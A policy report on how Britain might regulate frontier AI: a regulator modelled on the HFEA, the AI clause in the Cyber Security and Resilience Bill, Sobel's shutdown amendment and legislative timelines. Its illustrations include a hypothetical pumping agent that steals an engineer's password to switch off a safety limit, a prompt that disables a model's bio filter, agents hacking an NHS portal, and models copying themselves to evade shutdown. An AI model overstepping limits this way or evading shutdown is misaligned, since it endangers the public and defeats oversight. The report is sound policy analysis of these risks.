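A regulator with only frontier models to oversee could be quite small. With 50 staff at an average cost of £130,000 each, including pensions and offices, it would cost £6.5 million a year, or a little over £500,000 per developer if a dozen shared the bill. Building a second testing team of 100 specialists at £200,000 each would add £20 million before any spending on computing power. These figures are only illustrative, but a second testing team would cost so much more than the rest of the regulator that it should use AISI's tests rather than repeat them.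 It would still need a few people who could understand the results and challenge them.

Britain has created a regulator for a contested new technology before. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in 1978. In 1984, a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a statutory licensing body. While ministers prepared a law, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority, which began work in 1985. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) took over licensing in 1991.

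The HFEA's history shows that a voluntary system can prepare the way for a statutory one, as AISI's work could. Under the law, Parliament makes the moral choices and the HFEA decides individual cases. Parliament banned keeping a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days, and the HFEA licenses and inspects the clinics and researchers who work within that limit. When scientists developed a way to prevent some inherited diseases using donor mitochondria, the HFEA convened experts to review its safety. Parliament approved regulations allowing it in 2015, and the HFEA then decided which clinic could offer the treatment and to which patients. A frontier AI law could work similarly, with AISI supplying evidence, Parliament approving the limits and a regulator applying them to particular models.

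The HFEA's membership rules would be worth copying too. Its chair, deputy chair and at least half its members cannot be doctors or scientists involved in fertility treatment or embryo research. This reduces the risk of capture without excluding experts. An AI regulator would need a similar rule, since many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the developers.

Other features of fertility regulation would not transfer well. Fertility clinics have buildings and patients in Britain, so the HFEA can inspect them and they value a licence highly. A frontier developer may have no researchers or computers in the country. The 14-day limit is easy to check, whereas experts can reasonably disagree about how much a model helps someone make a virus. The HFEA also opened 13 years after Louise Brown's birth, a delay that was tolerable for IVF but would be far too long for frontier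 AI.

### Ofcom, a minister or private auditors

Some politicians oppose a new AI regulator. In the June Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, a peer who had served in the previous government wanted existing regulators to adopt principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. The industry body techUK welcomed the same general approach when the government proposed it in 2023. Its summary of the Lords committee's 2024 findings, *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, highlights the committee's calls for common auditing methods and for stronger sanctioning powers for some regulators.

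Ofcom is the most plausible existing regulator for this job. It has investigators, lawyers and experience of fining foreign technology companies. It also oversees the security of telecoms networks with advice from the NCSC, so it already deals with some sensitive information. But it would have to hire frontier AI specialists or rely on AISI, and its existing work would still come first. Its investigation of X over Grok had lasted nine months without a finding, which suggests that it would need faster procedures to enforce a law about imminent launches. In 2024 Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, warned that British regulators in general lacked resources compared with the big developers.

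Ofcom's duty to consider economic growth could also make it hesitate to stop a popular product. An Act could say that safety comes first when a model crosses one of the approved limits. But Parliament would then have given Ofcom a new purpose, procedures and team, so using Ofcom might save fairly little compared with creating a separate regulator.

A minister could start sooner than any of these bodies, because the department and its lawyers already exist. For comparison, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or reverse business deals that threaten national security, using intelligence they cannot publish. In 2022 the government used it to order Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell most of its stake in a factory in Newport. The company could challenge the decision in court, and ministers had to answer for it in Parliament.

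The government's clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill follows the ministerial model. Smith objects to how much discretion it would give politicians, who could also apply sanctions. That discretion would be more worrying if ministers used it often. A minister might ignore a serious finding while negotiating with a developer over a data centre, or exaggerate a minor one when angry with it. The Tony Blair Institute suggests a limited role for ministers instead. It thinks a new frontier regulator may eventually be necessary, and describes a debate about whether to create it soon or in a later bill, potentially with interim powers for secretaries of state.

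Private auditors could pay enough to compete with the laboratories for staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the British AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for customers and developers, at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. They suggest that AISI help set requirements for firms that assess AI for government, including for critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify firms that meet them. AISI's Inspect software, which other countries' institutes already use for testing, could give the firms a common set of tools. The proposal is meant to build a trustworthy market, not to let auditors enforce a frontier law, and AISI would need a wider remit even to carry out its part.

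Building safety shows why Parliament should be careful about going further. For decades, property developers in England could choose a private inspector to check that a building met regulations, and inspectors competed for their business. After the Grenfell Tower fire, Parliament ended that choice for high-rise residential buildings and gave the checks to a new Building Safety Regulator. AI auditors would face the same commercial pressure unless a public body assigned them to AI developers and set their fees. Auditors would also struggle to use secret intelligence, and a company has no constitutional reason to obey an auditor's order to stop. They could do the routine checks, but a public authority would have to enforce the law.

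Ministers have not chosen any of these designs for a general frontier law. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, only restated the policy of regulating most AI at the point of use, which does not answer the question for frontier models. In April 2026 Narayan said AISI's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions. Officials fear that AISI would lose its early access if there were a new regulator. That is a reason to write the rules on sharing information carefully, but a weaker reason to have no enforcer, since AISI lost access in September without one.

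A new regulator that uses AISI's tests looks like the best permanent arrangement, because it would draw on most of AISI's skill and be harder for ministers and companies to influence. A minister could hold a narrow version of the regulator's powers until it opened. Turning AISI into the regulator is the closest alternative, and would be better if the government could not find enough skilled people for two bodies.

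### A flaw three days before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on Thursday. On Monday, AISI's testers find a short prompt that switches off the model's filter on biological questions in 18 of 20 attempts. Without the filter, the model gives a novice more help with making a dangerous virus than the regulations allow. This timing is realistic, since AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra only days before its launch.

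At present, a company that thought AISI was exaggerating could launch on Thursday anyway.

If the regulator were separate, AISI would still call the company's engineers first, because they could start on a repair immediately. The Act would also require AISI to notify the regulator within a few hours, because its staff might otherwise be tempted to keep quiet to protect their relationship with the company. The notice would describe the dangerous ability, how reliably the prompt worked and what AISI thought would fix it, but would leave out anything the engineers had said in confidence.

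The company might reply on Tuesday that a novice would still need a laboratory and materials, and offer a new filter. The regulator's own specialists would have to judge whether that need mattered under the limit Parliament had approved. AISI could attack the new filter on Wednesday. If the filter withstood the attack, the launch could go ahead, perhaps on condition that the company closely monitor biological questions for the first few weeks. If the filter failed, the regulator could order a seven-day pause that evening and ask a court for more time if the company still had no adequate fix.

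An AISI with its own powers could issue the order without first explaining the problem to another organisation, which might save most of a day. But the people who found the flaw would also decide whether it justified a pause, and a tester who has just broken a filter may be too confident about how dangerous the result is. AISI could partly solve this by giving the decision to a separate panel, as the HFEA does when its inspectors report on a clinic. A harder problem is that AISI might not have found the flaw at all. If the testers had relied on an engineer's tip that the filter was weak, the threat of a fine might have kept that engineer silent.

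If the new regulator did not exist yet, AISI could brief a minister on Monday afternoon. The minister could ask the intelligence agencies whether anyone was likely to exploit the flaw, and could sign an order as quickly as a regulator could. But the company's chief executive might ring Downing Street to warn that a pause would put an investment at risk. The Act could make such a call less effective by requiring the minister to publish AISI's recommendation, with dangerous details removed, and explain any decision to reject it.

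Under any of these designs, the order would apply only to the model's supply in Britain. The company could still launch in the United States on Thursday, and someone there could use the prompt to make a virus that would spread to other countries. The regulator could share AISI's findings with the American and European authorities before the launch, but it would depend on them to act.

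## Getting AI powers through Parliament

Nobody could order that seven-day pause unless Parliament first passed an Act allowing it. In October 2026 the government added AI powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which was already most of the way through Parliament, instead of introducing a frontier AI bill.

| Stage | Date | Purpose of the stage | What happened on AI |
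|---|---|---|---|
| Commons first reading | 12 November 2025 | Publishes the bill, without debate | No AI clause |
| Commons second reading | 6 January 2026 | MPs debate the general idea | No AI clause |
| Commons committee | February | A small group of MPs examines each line | Ministers explain the rules on critical suppliers |
| Commons report and third reading | 16 June | Any MP can propose changes, then the House votes on the whole bill | Alex Sobel proposes shutdown powers |
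| Lords second reading | 14 July | Peers debate the general idea | No AI clause |
| Lords committee | From 1 September | Any peer can join the line-by-line examination | Lord Clement-Jones proposes shutdown powers; the government refuses to bring in AI developers |
| Lords report | 26 October | Peers settle the main disagreements, often by voting | Peers agree the government's AI clause |
| Lords third reading | 2 November | Peers tidy up the text | The clause stays in |
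| Commons consideration of Lords amendments | 24 November | MPs accept, reject or replace the Lords' changes | MPs' first chance to debate the clause |
| Royal Assent | Not confirmed by early December | The bill becomes an Act | None of the powers exists before this |

Both Houses have to agree on the same text before a bill can become law. In October, the Lords defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of whether the legislation was working and for a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). If MPs reject changes like these, the bill returns to the Lords and can go back and forth several times.

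MPs had already voted on a similar register in June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They also rejected a proposal for a strategy on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77. Margins like that usually let the government get its way in the Commons, and the Lords normally give in to the elected House eventually. The bill will very probably become law if it hasn't already. The AI clause was never the main obstacle, since the government had proposed it and neither October defeat concerned it.

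### A bill about essential services

The bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require operators of essential services to protect their computer systems. According to a committee debate in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, the bill extends the regulations to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity use. Regulators could also designate a supplier as critical to their sector, and ministers could add new sectors later.

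At second reading, when MPs decide whether they support a bill in principle, the minister told them that essential services meant sectors where a failure posed an "imminent threat to life". Another MP recalled this in the June debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The definition left out AI developers, as well as carmakers and shops, even though cyber attacks had recently cost Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer a great deal of money.

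When asked at the committee stage of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in February, Narayan, then a minister at DSIT, said that a data centre too small for the main rules could still be covered in part, as a critical supplier, if essential services depended on it (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). The critical supplier rules later became the most likely way for the bill to apply to an AI developer.

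A bill normally lapses if Parliament has not finished with it when the session ends. MPs can vote to carry a bill over to the next session, as they did with this bill. The government reintroduced it at report stage on 14 May, the day after the King's Speech (UK Parliament, 2026). A frontier AI bill introduced late in a session would also need to be carried over.

Parliament's rules also require amendments to be relevant to a bill's subject. This bill's long title, the formal statement of its purpose, limits it to the security and resilience of computer systems that essential activities rely on. An MP could therefore propose a power to deal with AI that threatens the electricity grid, but a duty to test whether every frontier model could help someone make biological weapons would almost certainly have been out of order. Ministers who want a general AI law will have to introduce a separate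 bill.

### Sobel's shutdown clause

Alex Sobel, who later in the year presented the bill to ban superintelligence, proposed the most ambitious AI amendment at Commons report stage. It would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one. ControlAI backed it. The parliamentary record, Sobel (2026), *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, lists 11 other MPs as sponsors: seven Labour, two Conservative, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

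The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant computer network had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result could be catastrophic. The amendment defined a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Within seven days of giving the order, the minister would have had to report to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House.

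Its most practical part would have required data centre operators to prepare for a shutdown. They would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line open to the minister and rehearse regularly. Failing to prepare would have been an offence. After a shutdown, the operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. Without preparations like these, an official with the legal power to stop a system might spend the first hours of an emergency finding out whom to contact.

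The amendment was narrower than the campaign for it suggested. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the power would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. But the amendment covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, which would exclude a secret model still in training. The minister could also have acted only after a network had been compromised, so the power could not have been used against a public model that could help someone make a virus but had not attacked anything.

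A British minister also could not switch off a data centre in Texas. Closing a British one could disrupt other services, because the same building may host a hospital's records or a bank's payments. The option to stop a single AI system was therefore more useful than the option to close the whole site. The amendment let operators ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation, which is one way to settle who pays for a mistaken halt.

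A more modest amendment in the same debate would have used reports the bill already required. If the national cyber incident team received a report of an incident that materially involved machine learning, it would have had 72 hours to send AISI the relevant technical information. This would have cost very little, but AISI would have learned only what the victim knew. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's systems, the hospital might know almost nothing about why the agent did it.

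The government had not endorsed Sobel's proposal, and it did not become part of the bill. A failed amendment can still influence ministers. In the same debate Sir Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, wanted to stop British authorities sharing cyber information with countries that could not guarantee a fair trial. By October the government had decided to limit such sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. That would exclude China, which Duncan Smith had mostly talked about, but still allow sharing with the United States.

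### The government changes its mind

The Lords are a better place than the Commons to raise an awkward proposal, because peers can have any relevant amendment debated and the government has no majority there. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea of a shutdown power at committee stage. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the response that British firms also needed to rely less on foreign technology. The two problems are connected because a minister will hesitate to switch off a model if British organisations have nothing to replace it with, and a foreign government can cut off the same model without consulting the UK government. Chi Onwurah had raised the risk of a foreign cut-off in June, citing the American decision to withdraw foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

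In early September Baroness Lloyd, the cyber security minister, rejected bringing AI developers into the bill. On 7 September Narayan told MPs that AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own. By 12 October ministers were looking for ways to use the bill after all. Narayan's statement that day gave three examples: identifying and reporting near misses, reducing the risks AI creates across organisations, and learning from AI incidents so that others could avoid them.

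It is unclear what changed ministers' minds. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach on 10 September, just after Lloyd's refusal, and the breach was the kind of event Narayan described. The timetable may have mattered as much. Lords report stage, two weeks away, was the last practical opportunity to add something this large, since third reading is meant for tidying up. If ministers had missed it, they would have had to wait for another suitable bill.

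The government tabled its clause on 19 October and peers agreed it on 26 October. Narayan had promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. Two weeks left little time for this. Telecompaper reports that the government planned to consult industry later, before writing the detailed regulations.

### Who the AI clause covers

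The government's factsheet, *Agentic AI resilience measures*, presents the clause as being about operators of essential and digital services. Smith, writing in UnHerd, reads it as a power to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. The disagreement is mostly about who counts as a regulated person under the bill, meaning someone its rules can impose duties on.

The amendments that MPs debated in June list four kinds of organisation within the NIS regulations:

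- operators of essential services, such as hospitals, water companies and, under the bill, larger data centres
- digital service providers, meaning online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing companies
- managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT
- critical suppliers, which a regulator has to designate one by one

AI developers are not on the list, so a company does not become a regulated person just by training a frontier model. It could already be one if it also runs a cloud service, as Google does, but then the duties concern the cloud service. Otherwise a regulator would have to designate it as a critical supplier. Broadly, a company qualifies only if it supplies goods or services directly to one of the other three kinds of organisation and relies on computer systems to do so. A failure of those systems must also be able to disrupt the customer's service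 badly enough to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. The regulator must hear the company's side before deciding.

Suppose a water company pays an American developer for an agent that schedules its pumps. One night the agent finds that a safety limit is blocking the cheapest schedule. It obtains an engineer's password and turns the limit off. Another engineer notices in the morning and restores it, and nobody loses their water supply.

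The water company would probably have nothing to report under the 2018 regulations, because the service was never disrupted. The bill widens reporting to some incidents that could have caused serious disruption, and regulations under the AI clause could require reports of near misses like this one. The regulator could then question the water company, inspect its systems and tell it to restrict what the agent can do. The factsheet's description is accurate for all of these measures, because the duties fall on the operator.

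But the water company may not be able to explain why the agent took the password. The developer has the records of the agent's training and earlier tests, and may have similar reports from other customers. The regulator would probably have to designate the developer as a critical supplier before it could demand them. The developer seems likely to qualify, since it sells the agent directly to the water company and runs it on its own servers.

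The servers' location in America would not matter. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill covers companies that provide relevant services in the UK, even if they are established elsewhere. Smith is therefore right that the bill can reach foreign AI developers, but only if they have a British customer of the right kind and a regulator decides that the customer depends on them. "Anywhere in the world" is accurate about where a company may be, but it makes the group of companies covered sound much larger than it is.

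Smith also thinks that the developer of an open-weight model could become a critical supplier if an energy company built something on the model. This is much less convincing, because the energy company can download the model and run it on its own computers without signing a contract with the developer or even telling the developer. It would be hard to argue that the developer was directly supplying a service. The same difficulty could arise when a company rents a model through a cloud provider, since the cloud provider might be the direct supplier.

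### Inspections, fines and what comes later

If regulators could use the inspection and testing powers Smith describes against a designated developer, they would have something close to a legal right of access to its models. This would still be a poor substitute for pre-release testing, because a regulator can designate a company only once an essential service depends on it, and by then the model is usually on sale.

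The powers would also depend on people with the expertise to use them. The inspectors who check a water company's cyber defences are unlikely to be able to assess a frontier model, so they would need AISI's help. Martin reports that peers on the Lords National Resilience Committee were already worried that regulators lacked the resources for the bill's ordinary work, and in November urged ministers to make sure regulators could enforce it.

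The highest ordinary fine in the bill as introduced is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the AI regulations used the same limit, a developer with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £800 million, though collecting it could be difficult.

A different part of the bill may give ministers better leverage. In August the government proposed a power to order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, or to modify, disable or remove products already installed. It adapts the law that Britain used to remove equipment made by the Chinese manufacturer Huawei from its 5G networks (Martin (2026), *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). The power covers services as well as equipment, so it would seem to include AI models. A British water company could not easily ignore an order to switch off an AI agent, even if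 the agent's Californian developer ignored British inspectors. The minister would need national security grounds, and an agent stealing passwords at a water company might well meet that test.

The clause leaves ministers to set many of the most important practical details in later regulations, after consultation, such as what counts as an AI near miss, how quickly an operator must report one and what evidence to keep. These details will determine whether reporting produces useful information or mostly paperwork. Until ministers make those regulations, the clause places few new duties on companies. Compliance Hub (2026) expects the bill as a whole to have little practical effect until about 2028.

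Even with good regulations, the clause would help only a little with the cases that have caused most concern. If an OpenAI agent broke into an NHS portal from outside, the NHS body would be a regulated person and might have to report the attack, but the attack would not make OpenAI its supplier. Unless a regulator had already designated OpenAI for some other service, the British authorities would get the NHS body's account of the incident and would still have to ask OpenAI for its own. A model that gives someone instructions for making a virus may never touch an essential service's computers.

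### How much power ministers should have

Smith objects that the clause is too broad and appeared too quickly, and asks where the democratic scrutiny is. The complaint about speed is hard to answer because neither House examined the clause at committee stage, where MPs had earlier spent days on definitions of data centres. The Lords have a committee that checks bills for excessive ministerial powers, but it had only a week to study this clause.

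Smith predicted that the Lords debate on 26 October would probably be the only real chance to examine the clause. MPs had another chance on 24 November, when they were due to consider the Lords' changes. Such a debate usually lasts a few hours and covers every change to the bill. MPs can amend the Lords' changes but cannot call witnesses or go through the text line by line.

The concern about breadth goes beyond AI. Raconteur's *New cyber security and resilience bill sets sights on ransomware supply-side attacks* overstated an early plan when it described ministers updating cyber rules "without going through Parliament". Ministers still have to put the regulations before Parliament, as Osborne Clarke notes. But the Commons has not rejected any since 1979, so in practice a minister with the power to make regulations can expect to get the ones the government wants.

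Ministers could also use regulations to decide who is covered. The August proposal would let them extend the power over suppliers to any person they consider to be carrying on an essential activity in the UK or providing essential goods or services. A minister might decide that supplying a frontier model was essential because so many businesses depended on it. There would be a reasonable case for that, but it would be a major decision about the AI industry, and MPs would have only a yes-or-no vote on it.

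Ministers can argue for broad powers on the grounds that a detailed statute would soon be out of date. The bill's history supports this argument. By November it had been in development for more than five years. The government introduced it in 2025 without a clause on AI agents, and within a year ministers thought it needed one. If Parliament had given them a suitably flexible power at the start, they would not have had to add a clause in a fortnight.

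This is a good argument for leaving technical details to regulations. Parliament would gain little by debating how many hours of an agent's records a water company should keep, and the right number will change. It is a weaker argument for leaving out of the statute who can be regulated, when officials may inspect them, how large a fine can be and how a company can appeal, because these rules don't need rewriting whenever a new model comes out. Sobel's amendment had gaps, but it defined the emergency, required a report within seven days and gave operators a route to the High Court, while leaving the technical requirements to regulations.

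The late start was easier to defend than it looks, because the next suitable bill might have been years away. But if the regulations are unlikely to have much effect before 2028, Parliament could have spent a few more weeks on the clause with little added risk to safety. Ministers could also have published draft regulations alongside it to show MPs and peers how they meant to use the power.

Reviews would help too, if they came often enough. The version that MPs debated in June required ministers to report on the legislation every five years, and the Liberal Democrats wanted a report every three. Both intervals are long for rules about AI agents. Parliament could instead make the AI regulations expire after two years unless both Houses voted to renew them. Ministers could still act quickly, but they would have to return with evidence that the rules were working. MPs could ask at each renewal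 why a particular developer was covered or left out.

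## Working out whether regulation can arrive in time

The AI clause in the cyber bill may have little effect before 2028, and ministers have not introduced a general frontier AI law. Corbett reports that Jonathan Reynolds said on 6 December that it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away". But ministers have changed their minds about AI before, and in autumn 2026 it took them about five weeks. If they did so again now, whether the law came in time would depend on what it had to precede.

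### Three meanings of "in time"

The strictest meaning of "in time" is "before the next generation of models", and no British law is likely to meet that deadline. The leading developers release new models several times a year, while even a quick Act would probably take most of a year to create an enforceable duty. The law could still apply to the generation released after it took effect.

A law could instead aim to be in force before a named capability appears. This requires naming the capability in advance and having a way to test for it. The capability might be giving a novice substantial help in making a dangerous virus, or an agent copying itself to outside servers and continuing to run after its developer tries to stop it. For unaided hacking, a law would already be late, because two OpenAI models have broken into AISI's hardest simulated network without help. A late law could still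 control who gets such a model without its safeguards, unless a developer has already published a similar model's weights.

The third meaning is "before a serious incident in Britain". Nobody can predict the date of such an incident, only estimate its probability. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, about rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. But a dangerous capability may exist for years before anyone uses it, and a fairly weak model can do damage if its target is badly protected. Luck also matters, since the portal that OpenAI's agent broke into in June could as easily have been British.

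A law in force at the end of 2027 could therefore be too late for the next few models and for autonomous hacking, but early enough for some biological dangers and for the first serious British incident. The relevant date in each case is when a company first has to obey a new duty, which can be a year or more after Royal Assent.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The social control of technology* (1980), Collingridge explained why it is hard to regulate a technology at the right time. Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social effects well enough to know what to control. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism*, 2018). By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology and it is hard to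 change.

In 2023 the British minister Michelle Donelan warned against legislating too early, while the risks were still unclear. In 2026 another minister, Reynolds, warned that Britain could lose access to models it relies on if it passed a law. If both were right, any good time to legislate fell between the two warnings, and there may never have been one.

Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse. Developers revise their models quickly, outsiders cannot easily see how the models work, many sectors use the same ones, and a failure in one system can spread to others.

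A related claim, the "pacing problem", is that law always trails technology. For example, the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add the rules during negotiations. Britain's Online Safety Act took even longer and still left out some chatbots.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article about environmental and safety regulation, finds that rules often lag and then catch up, as they did with car pollution. Regulators have done well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, or when a few competent organisations run a dangerous system and can build in several layers of protection, as in civil aviation and nuclear power. They have struggled most with newly discovered kinds of risk, risks that depend on how people respond to a technology,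 and "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities".

That last phrase describes frontier AI fairly well, though some of its risks are easier to regulate than others. A virus makes people ill in the same way whether or not a chatbot helped to create it, and only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. Open-weight models are harder to regulate. According to the article, catching up later counts as success only if the harm is neither sudden nor irreversible. Rules that arrive after a developer has published dangerous weights do not meet that condition.

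Chesterman (2023) argues that the question about an emerging technology is when to regulate it, not whether to. Collingridge recommended making decisions that people could easily correct once they knew more, rather than waiting for better predictions. The committee's call for more flexible regulation takes a similar approach. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it was in 2023, because AISI has spent three years measuring what models can do, and nobody now has to predict whether a model will be able to break into a company network.

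### How long comparable laws took

The table counts from the first official document that proposed each set of rules to the first new duty on companies.

| Law | First proposal | Bill or formal draft | Enactment | First new duty | Months in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act 2023 | April 2019 | March 2022 | October 2023 | January 2025, for pornography publishers | 69 |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (digital markets part) | March 2019 | April 2023 | May 2024 | June 2026, for Google search | 87 |
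| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | November 2018 | November 2023 | May 2024 | Main duties planned for the second half of 2027 | At least 104 |
| EU AI Act | February 2020 | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025, bans on certain uses | 60 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | April 2025 | 12 April 2025 | 12 April 2025 | Powers available at once | Less than 1 |

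The point from which to start timing a law is debatable. The count for the Online Safety Act begins with the white paper that proposed a duty of care, but Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation that helped develop the idea, starts its chronology with a green paper in October 2017. Seven culture secretaries worked on the policy between then and January 2023.

Parliament took up only part of that time. The white paper consultation ran for 12 weeks in 2019, according to TIGA, the video games trade body, but the government did not publish its initial response until February 2020. Ministers published a draft bill in May 2021, and a joint committee of both Houses reported on it that December (Digital Policy Alert, *Introduced Online Safety Bill establishing framework for harmful content regulation*). Parliament received the bill itself in March 2022, 35 months into the 69. Another 15 months passed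 between Royal Assent and the first duty.

The Digital Markets Act shows how long the stage after Royal Assent can be. The Act needed "a wave of secondary legislation and guidance" (RPC, *News Flash*, 2024), and the business secretary had to approve the guidance from the regulator, the CMA. The regime began in January 2025, but the CMA had to investigate Google before giving it "strategic market status" that October. On 3 June 2026 the CMA told Google to let publishers keep their work out of its AI search features. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology news site, reports that Google has nine months to comply in full.

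But Google began testing the new control the same day instead of waiting nine months, and it plans to offer it worldwide (Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). This is only one example, and it concerns publishing rather than safety, but it is some evidence that one country's rule can change a global AI product.

The EU's law took longer to apply to frontier developers than the EU row suggests. Their duties began in August 2025, about five and a half years after the EU's white paper, and the Commission could not fine them until a year later.

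California was much faster, partly because SB 53 was a second attempt. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, had introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, 23 months before SB 53 took effect, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 also required less, and it needed no new regulator because the state's attorney general enforces it. Britain could probably copy that law quickly, but doing so would not give it access to models or the power to halt a release.

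The British government said in February 2024 that binding rules would probably be needed, but 34 months later there is still no bill. Drafting cannot explain the delay, and in October Breese described a government still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

### A steel law in one day

On Saturday 12 April 2025, MPs and peers returned from their Easter break to pass the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act. British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, had stopped buying enough raw material for the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. A furnace that runs out and cools may never work again, so ministers wanted the power to keep the plant going. Jonathan Reynolds was the minister who took the bill through the Commons.

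The government could act quickly because the problem was specific. Ministers knew the company, the site and roughly how many days they had. They wanted to keep the furnaces alight. That required no new scientific standard, and civil servants could travel to Scunthorpe to make sure it happened. The Act created no regulator, and the main opposition party did not try to block it.

A frontier AI law has few of these advantages. Most of the companies are abroad, experts disagree about the deadline, and somebody has to define what makes a model too dangerous. A closer match would be an Act passed in one day that ordered a British data centre to stop running a system that was already causing damage. Officials could write most of that bill in advance.

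The steel law also had drawbacks. Parliament had only hours to examine its powers to direct a private business, which are backed by criminal penalties. The Act has no expiry date, although opposition politicians had asked for one.

### Three timetables from December 2026

The timetables below are rough estimates for an Act that would give AISI access to models, require incident reports and let a regulator pause a release. They assume ministers decide to start this month, and each month of delay adds a month to each total.

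| Step | Fast | Ordinary | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation and response | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Drafting the bill | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| Parliament | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| Regulations and guidance | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| Recruiting the regulator | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Total if nothing overlaps | 25 | 50 | 81 |
| Time saved by overlapping | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| First enforceable duty | December 2027 | September 2029 | March 2032 |

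Recruitment saves the most time because it can happen entirely alongside the other work. Lawyers can start drafting during the consultation if they begin with the parts ministers have already settled. Officials can write draft regulations while Parliament debates the bill. But ministers cannot make the regulations until the Act has passed, and Parliament then needs time to approve them.

The fast timetable needs a narrow bill and help from the opposition parties. Ministers would consult for a few weeks, using the committee's ten gaps and whatever survives of the testing law that Starmer's ministers worked on. They would introduce the bill in April 2027 and get it through Parliament before the summer break in late July. The current session could end before the bill passes, so MPs might have to vote to carry it over. This timetable is possible, but one serious dispute with the Lords would push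 the Act into the autumn.

The ordinary timetable allows a 12-week consultation, three months for the government to respond, and a year in Parliament, slightly less than the Digital Markets Act took. This timetable carries a serious political risk because Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, a month before the first duty would begin. A new government could inherit an Act whose regulations had not yet been made and decide never to make them.

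The slow timetable resembles the Online Safety Act's, with a joint committee examining a draft bill first. The committee's work might well improve the law, but the duties would start in 2032, probably under a different government.

### How far AI could move in the meantime

METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can finish. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Among models from 2024 and 2025, it doubled about every four months.

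AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, gave a figure of roughly eight months for the length of cyber tasks that models could do unaided. The tasks and the years differ, so the estimates do not directly contradict each other. But they lead to very different results over the life of a bill:

growth in task length = 2^(months until the first duty ÷ months per doubling)

Incidents need a different calculation. If the chance of a serious incident is the same each year, the chance that the law comes first is:

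(1 − yearly chance)^(months until the first duty ÷ 12)

| Timetable | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Law comes first if yearly chance is 5% | Law comes first if yearly chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 12 months | 3 times | 8 times | 95% | 80% |
| Ordinary, 33 months | 17 times | About 300 times | 87% | 54% |
| Slow, 63 months | About 235 times | About 55,000 times | 76% | 31% |

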